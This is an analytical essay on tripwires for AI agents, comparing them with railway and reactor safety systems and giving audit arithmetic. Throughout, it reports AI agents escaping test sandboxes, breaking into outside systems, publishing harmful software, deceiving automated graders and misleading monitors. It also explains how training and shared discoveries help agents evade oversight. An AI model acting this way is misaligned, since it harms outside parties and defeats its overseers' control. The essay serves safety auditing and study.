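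Suppose five developers use the same firm, which has a 2% chance each year of leaving a test environment open and exposing all five. If each developer used a different firm with the same error rate, the chance that at least one was exposed would rise to 9.6% a year, but all five would almost never be exposed together. The average number of exposed developers is the same in both cases. Using several firms makes a simultaneous failure very unlikely, but it doesn't make any one test safer. The developers also lose the benefit of a single firm that can correct a mistake for all its clients at once.

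Checks that don't depend on the firm address the problem more directly. Anthropic now asks testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor each run as it happens. It also asks them to write network limits as instructions instead of claims. If someone has left a connection open, "you do not have internet access" is false, but "you should not access the internet" still makes sense.

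Both companies assumed that a sandbox made it safe to remove most other protections during a hacking test. This shared assumption was a more important weakness than their shared suppliers. An independent testing firm that made the same assumption would not have corrected it.

### Where the comparison with machinery fails

OpenAI's agents found another way around the safeguard within days of the July repairs, whereas a machine doesn't try a different way around its interlock after a technician replaces a faulty relay. The formula for the probability of failure on demand assumes a steady failure rate, so a developer can't safely apply it to an agent whose behaviour changes in response to the safeguard.

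Training can teach a model to evade its monitor. Suppose agents cheat in 1,000 training runs and a monitor catches 900. If the developer penalises those 900, training still rewards the other 100, and the model learns to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging evasion. OpenAI proposes hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise its reasoning.

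Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor without any penalty in training. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the most worrying of its incidents when tested on them. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour.

The evidence doesn't show consistent resistance to oversight. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its incidents. OpenAI found attempts to deceive automated graders but little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its monitors use. An agent that tries to deceive a grader is more like Volkswagen's engineers, who cheated on emissions tests, than like a relay. The remedies for anyone who gains by passing a test, such as unannounced checks under real conditions, apply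 here too.

Another difference is that an AI developer may run thousands of copies of one model. Identical trains can also share a design fault, as the Tangaras did, but one train can't pass on the fault's location to the rest. In July, agents working on separate tasks shared what they had found. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 runs will find it, and if the agents can communicate, the one that finds it can share it with the others.

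Such rare events are also easy to miss in a small trial. Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of revealing the problem.

Speed also differs, although the incidents varied. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern, and gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. A central control can then stop further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. If each step took the full time allowed, the response would take about an hour and a half.

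That would have been fast enough in July. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But in one of Anthropic's incidents, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 outside computers in about an hour. A response that started at publication could have come too late. The model had already taken many steps on the internet before publishing the software, so a monitor that reacted to the first of them would have had much more time.

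If an action can do harm within minutes, the safeguard has to act without waiting for a person. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts someone. When harm would take longer, a person can decide what to do, provided that the run stops if nobody responds.

### What is easier with software

To test an AI agent's monitor, a developer can run the same simulated emergency thousands of times, then change one detail and run it again, whereas nobody can stage thousands of real emergencies to test a refinery's shutdown system. If the monitor misses nothing in 3,000 varied runs, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous runs of that kind.

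Anthropic used this method to compare models in a reconstruction of its most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do on the real internet.

Tests that are easy to run also can't make up for a narrow choice of cases. Anthropic reports that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. Three successes out of three are compatible with a monitor that catches only 37% of such incidents. OpenAI refined its monitors with knowledge of the July incident, so the replay shows that they can catch a repetition but is weaker evidence that they would catch an incident that unfolds differently.

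Another advantage is complete records, which the investigators at Waterfall lacked. Anthropic searched about 481 million old transcripts for missed incidents. Software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four cases and no others as severe. Because the reviewer was itself a Claude model, people should also check a random sample, including some transcripts that the software did not flag.

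Developers can also change software much faster than railways can modify trains. The first warning about the Tangara pedal came more than 14 years before the accident, while OpenAI altered its test system within two days of the alert on 5 July. But that speed also let OpenAI restart the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. An update also reaches every copy at once, along with any mistake it introduces. Developers should therefore repeat every test after each change, not just the one that prompted the change.

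### Pauses and wider monitoring

Both companies stopped some work while they made changes. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pauses delayed work at both companies, but each decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

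The wider monitoring appears to have helped in the September incident. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, while the training run was still under way. But the incident also showed that a configuration error could still open a path to the internet two months after the July incident.

OpenAI then removed that path from frontier training instead of only monitoring it. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes OpenAI's offline training environments and large-scale attempts by its own models to break out of them. The attempts exposed previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October. Testing a barrier with the strongest available model is sensible, but the developer has to repeat the test with each new model because a stronger one may find flaws that its predecessor could not.

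On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this. The fixes should not be counted as working until someone has tested them, just as an engineer would test a repaired trip before relying on it.

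### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI developers use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

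The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describe the main proposals:

- Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run.
- The managers responsible for the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.
- Developers track whether a model recognises tests, and set limits that block further progress.
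- Agents' records go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The automatic pause is the strongest of these because it turns an alarm into a fail-safe trip. The run stops if the person on call is asleep or the message never arrives.

The vetoes are harder to assess. If three managers judged independently and each had a 50% chance of missing a serious flaw, all three would miss it one time in eight. But they would read the same document and work for the same company, so their judgments would not be fully independent. One of them could instead commission a separate test of the safety case's main claim. Linking performance reviews to incidents gives managers a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to classify them as minor, so someone outside the training team should decide how serious each one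 was.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The July break-in happened during testing, although agents had developed some of the behaviour behind it in training. A safety case that ended with the training run would not have covered the decision to test the model without its usual monitors.

OpenAI has since proposed a broader rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability limit. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Developers would then need run-time monitoring before they could build a stronger model, which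 is the right order if they can't add good monitoring afterwards.

The proposed measure of capability is weaker. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

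## Auditing a complete gate, with numbers

If developers must show that their safeguards are adequate, an auditor needs more than one good test score to judge them. A gate stops a dangerous event only if its signal covers the hazard, the gate is switched on, the detector reacts, and a person or machine acts in time. The auditor can check these steps in order and multiply the results.

### Four questions for the auditor

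| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signal cover the hazard? | A list of the ways the hazard could arise, written by someone who did not choose the signal, with the expected reading for each | The team defines the hazard by the test, so that a "dangerous" model is simply one that fails |
| Is the gate in service? | A log of every hour and every run without the gate, set against total running time | Nobody knows how many runs went unmonitored, or the gaps fall in the riskiest work |
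| Does it detect? | Results of realistic trials that the team did not use for tuning, including all the failures | A perfect score on cases the team has seen before |
| Does someone or something act in time? | Timings from unannounced drills, from the first sign to a complete stop, compared with how fast the harm develops | Staff acknowledged past alerts and let the run continue |

An auditor who starts with the third question may spend weeks on an excellent detector that watches for half of the hazard.

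The evidence should be a record of what happened, because a written procedure shows only what was supposed to happen. Hines (2026), in *Chief Inspector’s review*, complains that safety assurance on Britain's railways too often shows that arrangements exist on paper, with little evidence that they work in practice. An auditor can check what happened in practice by picking ten recent runs at random and asking for the monitor's record of each. If a fifth of all runs went unmonitored, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten has no record.

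### An illustrative gate

Suppose a developer runs AI agents on long programming tasks. A monitor reads the commands that agents send over the company's network and alerts an engineer when an agent tries to enter a system outside its task. The engineer can stop the run. A dangerous event is a run in which an agent would damage somebody else's system if nobody stopped it. The figures in this example are invented.

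| Step | Share that passes | Events remaining, of 10,000 | Events lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal covers the event | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| The monitor is in service | 98.6% | 8,874 | 126 |
| The monitor detects the event | 99% | 8,785 | 89 |
| The engineer stops the run in time | 80% | 7,028 | 1,757 |

share of dangerous events stopped = 0.90 × 0.986 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.703

The developer could truthfully call its detector 99% reliable, yet three dangerous events in ten get through.

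Each percentage is conditional on the step before it. The 99% is the detection rate when the monitor is on and the signal covers the event. If testers had included events the signal doesn't cover, they would have measured about 89%, and multiplying that by the 90% coverage would count the missed coverage twice.

The 98.6% is based on the monitor being off for five days a year, like the overridden trip described earlier, and on dangerous events being no more likely on those days. If 12% of dangerous events happen on those days, the gate stops only 63% of the total. The 80% has to come from real alerts or surprise drills, because engineers who expect a drill respond faster.

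Coverage is usually the least certain of the four, because auditors can't count routes that nobody has thought of. If coverage is between 70% and 95%, the gate stops between 55% and 74% of dangerous events. The auditor should report that range, because a single figure such as 70% would overstate how much anyone knows.

### Which improvement helps most

| Change to the gate | Dangerous events stopped |
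|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| The detector misses one event in 1,000 instead of one in 100 | 70.9% |
| The monitor is never off | 71.3% |
| The signal covers 95% of events | 74.2% |
| The engineer acts in time on 90% of alerts | 79.1% |
| Both of the last two changes | 83.5% |

Making the detector ten times as good adds less than one percentage point, while halving the engineer's failures adds nearly nine. The developer might halve those failures by having the run pause automatically when nobody answers an alert. A research team may still prefer to work on the detector, because detection is easy to measure and improve on a benchmark.

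The developer might instead add a second monitor. If it reads the same network commands and alerts the same engineer, it helps only when the first monitor is off or misses something, and the share of events stopped rises from 70.3% to 72.0%. A second monitor with its own engineer, and with failures unrelated to the first one's, raises the share to about 86%. But neither monitor can detect 1,000 of the roughly 1,430 events that still get through. Stopping more than 90% of events would therefore require a monitor that reads a different signal, however many copies of the existing one the developer adds.

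The ceiling can also fall if agents learn to avoid the network commands that the monitor checks. If half of all dangerous events then take other routes, the original gate stops only 39% of the total.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the detector catches all 300 simulated dangerous events in a test. A detector that missed 1% of events would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of catching all 300, which is about 5%. The testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero or even as low as one in 1,000.

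For n trials without a failure and a true failure rate of p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a convenient rule:

clean trials needed for 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ failure rate claimed

Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers who plan to allow one failure need 473 trials to support a claim of one failure in 100, compared with 299 if they allow none. If they correct the fault and rerun the same cases, they learn mainly that those cases now pass.

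The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real events. Testers may learn little more from three hundred small variations on one attack than from a single trial.

Trials of the detector also leave the other three steps untested. Ten drills of the whole illustrative gate, using a realistic mix of dangerous events, would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one failure. Someone who did not design the gate should write the drill scenarios, which would then be more likely to include routes that the signal misses.

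### The limits of testing for very high reliability

In 1993 two papers argued that testing cannot establish the reliability that people demand of the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time t₀. With a mathematical description of that ignorance, they derive:

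chance of a further time t without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and one chance in ten of lasting another 9,000. An assessor can give it an even chance of another billion clean hours only after observing a billion.

One way around this that Littlewood and Strigini examine is to find and remove faults, but testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each later correction improves the program less. In the data they give for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure. The total testing time behind those estimates grew faster, from 22 times the estimated average to 71 times. A correction can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one.

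An assessor can also rely on the record of the people or methods that produced the system. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successes that is 86%. A developer whose gate held for five models can therefore be only modestly confident about the sixth, and less so if the sixth is much more capable. A good record and clean tests together support a stronger claim than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the gain is not dramatic.

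In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli express the same problem in years. They consider a system that is allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, because testers can supply those inputs much faster than they arrive in service. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They set such systems aside because aircraft controls handle ten or more inputs a second. A simple trip that faces one demand a month comes much closer to the exception, provided that somebody can also check quickly whether each response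 was right. A valve that takes a minute to close would be too slow to test this way.

Cheaper computing has since weakened part of the argument. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can simulate far more tests than they could twenty years earlier. The main doubt is then whether the test software and the rule for judging responses are correct. If there is a 1% chance that the test software records misses as passes, a million clean runs can't raise confidence in the result above 99%. AI developers who replay thousands of simulated emergencies should audit their test software for the same reason.

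Other engineers reject this approach. Some think putting a probability on a design fault makes no sense, and that asking for one invites self-deception. Others agree that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and conclude that regulators are right to certify systems built by approved methods. Littlewood and Strigini answer that neither group can show that its preferred methods produce safer systems without estimating how often those systems fail. That answer seems right, although it leaves the regulator with only a weak estimate.

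Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though later writers often attribute one to them. The reliability that testing can establish depends on the system. A device simple enough to analyse completely may have no design faults. Evidence of careful design then supports a claim about the probability that it has none, which is different from claiming that it has a low failure rate.

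Designers required the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England to fail on no more than one demand in ten million, and by 2011 the requirement for a proposed British reactor was one in a billion. The illustrative gate, by contrast, fails on three events in ten, for reasons that a few drills would reveal.

### How often tripwires succeed

We can't estimate how often tripwires work from accident reports, because investigators seldom open a file when a tripwire has worked. Fifty accident reports will describe fifty failures whether the devices fail on half of their demands or on one in 10,000. To estimate the success rate, we need operating data that include a count of demands.

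Nuclear regulators have some of the best. A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down by inserting control rods when a measurement leaves its safe range. In studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, engineers reviewed about 15,000 event records from Westinghouse reactors and 7,000 from General Electric reactors, covering 1984 to 1995. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* give these estimates for one main design from each maker:

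| | Westinghouse | General Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system fails | Once in 45,000 demands | Once in 170,000 |
| Share of failures from common causes | About 95% | Nearly all |
| Automatic system and operator's manual shutdown both fail | Once in 180,000 | Once in 380,000 |

The last row shows the effect of shared parts. The General Electric study assumed that the operator fails to shut the reactor down one time in a hundred. Manual shutdown would have cut failures by 99% if it were fully independent, but it cut them by only 55% because the operator's signal passes through some of the same relays and valves as the automatic signal. The reduction was larger at Westinghouse plants, about 75%, because the manual signal bypasses two circuit cards whose joint failure accounts for nearly half of the automatic system's unreliability.

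These figures are calculated from component failures and tests. Nobody has watched a reactor protection system respond to 45,000 real demands. Confirming the Westinghouse figure directly would take about 136,000 demands without a failure, by the rule for clean trials. The study's uncertainty range spans a factor of ten. For the backup shutdown valves at General Electric plants, the engineers had no failure data and did not know how often staff tested them. They assumed a test every 18 months and recommended verifying this.

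Real failures have also been messier than those in the model. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1980, before the period of the study, 76 of 185 control rods failed to insert fully on demand. Regular testing probably prevented some later failures. General Electric plants had to test a tenth of their control rods every four months, which the engineers believe helped staff find deteriorating valves in time.

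*The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft by an industry body, the Train Protection Strategy Group, gives a direct count of demands on the automatic braking system that the crew at Wootton Bassett had disabled. Between January 2002 and April 2013, trains on British railways passed red signals 1,770 times in circumstances where TPWS was meant to trigger the brakes. It failed to do so five times. In one case a technician had wrongly removed a fuse, and in another a power failure had blacked out a signal and its TPWS equipment. In two more, staff had isolated TPWS on the train after finding a fault. Nobody established the cause of the fifth.

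| What counts as a failure | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An undetected equipment fault | 1 of 1,770 | 0.06% |
| Any reason that TPWS did not call for the brakes | 5 of 1,770 | 0.28% |
| The driver reset TPWS and drove on after it had stopped the train | 41 of 929 | 4.4% |

The Train Protection Strategy Group rightly uses the lowest figure to check the equipment against an equipment standard, but a passenger would want to know all three. An auditor would count the removed fuse and the isolated units under whether the gate is in service, and the resets under what people do after it acts. The industry's risk model assumes that TPWS fails on 2% of demands once such errors are included, more than 30 times the equipment figure.

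The resets also matter when choosing the threshold. The group was concerned that needless braking at speed restrictions lowered drivers' opinion of TPWS and might make them more willing to reset it after passing a red signal. Total brake demands at speed restrictions fell from an average of 59 a month to 36 over about nine years, mainly because drivers learned where they happened and adjusted their speed.

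The 0.28% figure applies only where TPWS is fitted. The railway fitted it at about 13,000 signals, or 42% of the total, though these protect junctions, where collisions are most likely. The designers also assumed that every train could brake at 12% of gravitational acceleration, which many of the faster trains can't. On slippery rails, a train may brake too weakly even when TPWS works. Railway Gazette links slippery rails to collisions at Salisbury in 2021 and Talerddig in 2024.

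The count also omits successes. In a written answer to Parliament, Jamieson (2003) said that the monthly reports on signals passed at danger left out the occasions when TPWS stopped a train before it reached the red signal. Speeding records probably miss failures instead. According to *Train operations*, from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, automatic detection does not cover the whole network, so many speeding trains, each a demand that no tripwire met, probably go unrecorded.

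*Signals passed at danger*, from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, reports that the risk from trains passing red signals has fallen greatly since TPWS was introduced. The fall can't all be attributed to TPWS, because the industry also withdrew its oldest carriages and paid more attention to drivers' errors in the same years. RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger* reports that the fall has levelled off over the last 10 to 15 years.

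One terrible accident can easily outweigh such data in people's minds. *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* (White, 2026) describes a collision on 19 June 2026, when a passenger train near Elstow passed a red signal at 58 mph and hit a stationary train. Its driver died and more than 160 passengers were hurt. Investigators were still examining why the train had passed the signal. The accident counts as a TPWS failure only if both the signal and the train had the equipment and it did not work. It was a coverage problem if the signal had no TPWS, and a timing problem if the brakes came on too late.

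AI developers could count demands in the same way, but they can't get the total from a gate's own log, because the gate raises no alert for the events it misses. The railway can count TPWS failures because it also learns of passed red signals by other means. A developer would need reviewers to look for dangerous runs without using the gate's alerts, for example by reading a random sample of transcripts and following up outside complaints. If they found 20 such runs and the gate had stopped 14, the estimated success rate would be 70%, with a 95% range from 46% to 88%. If the gate had stopped 140 out of 200, the range would narrow to between 63% and 76%.
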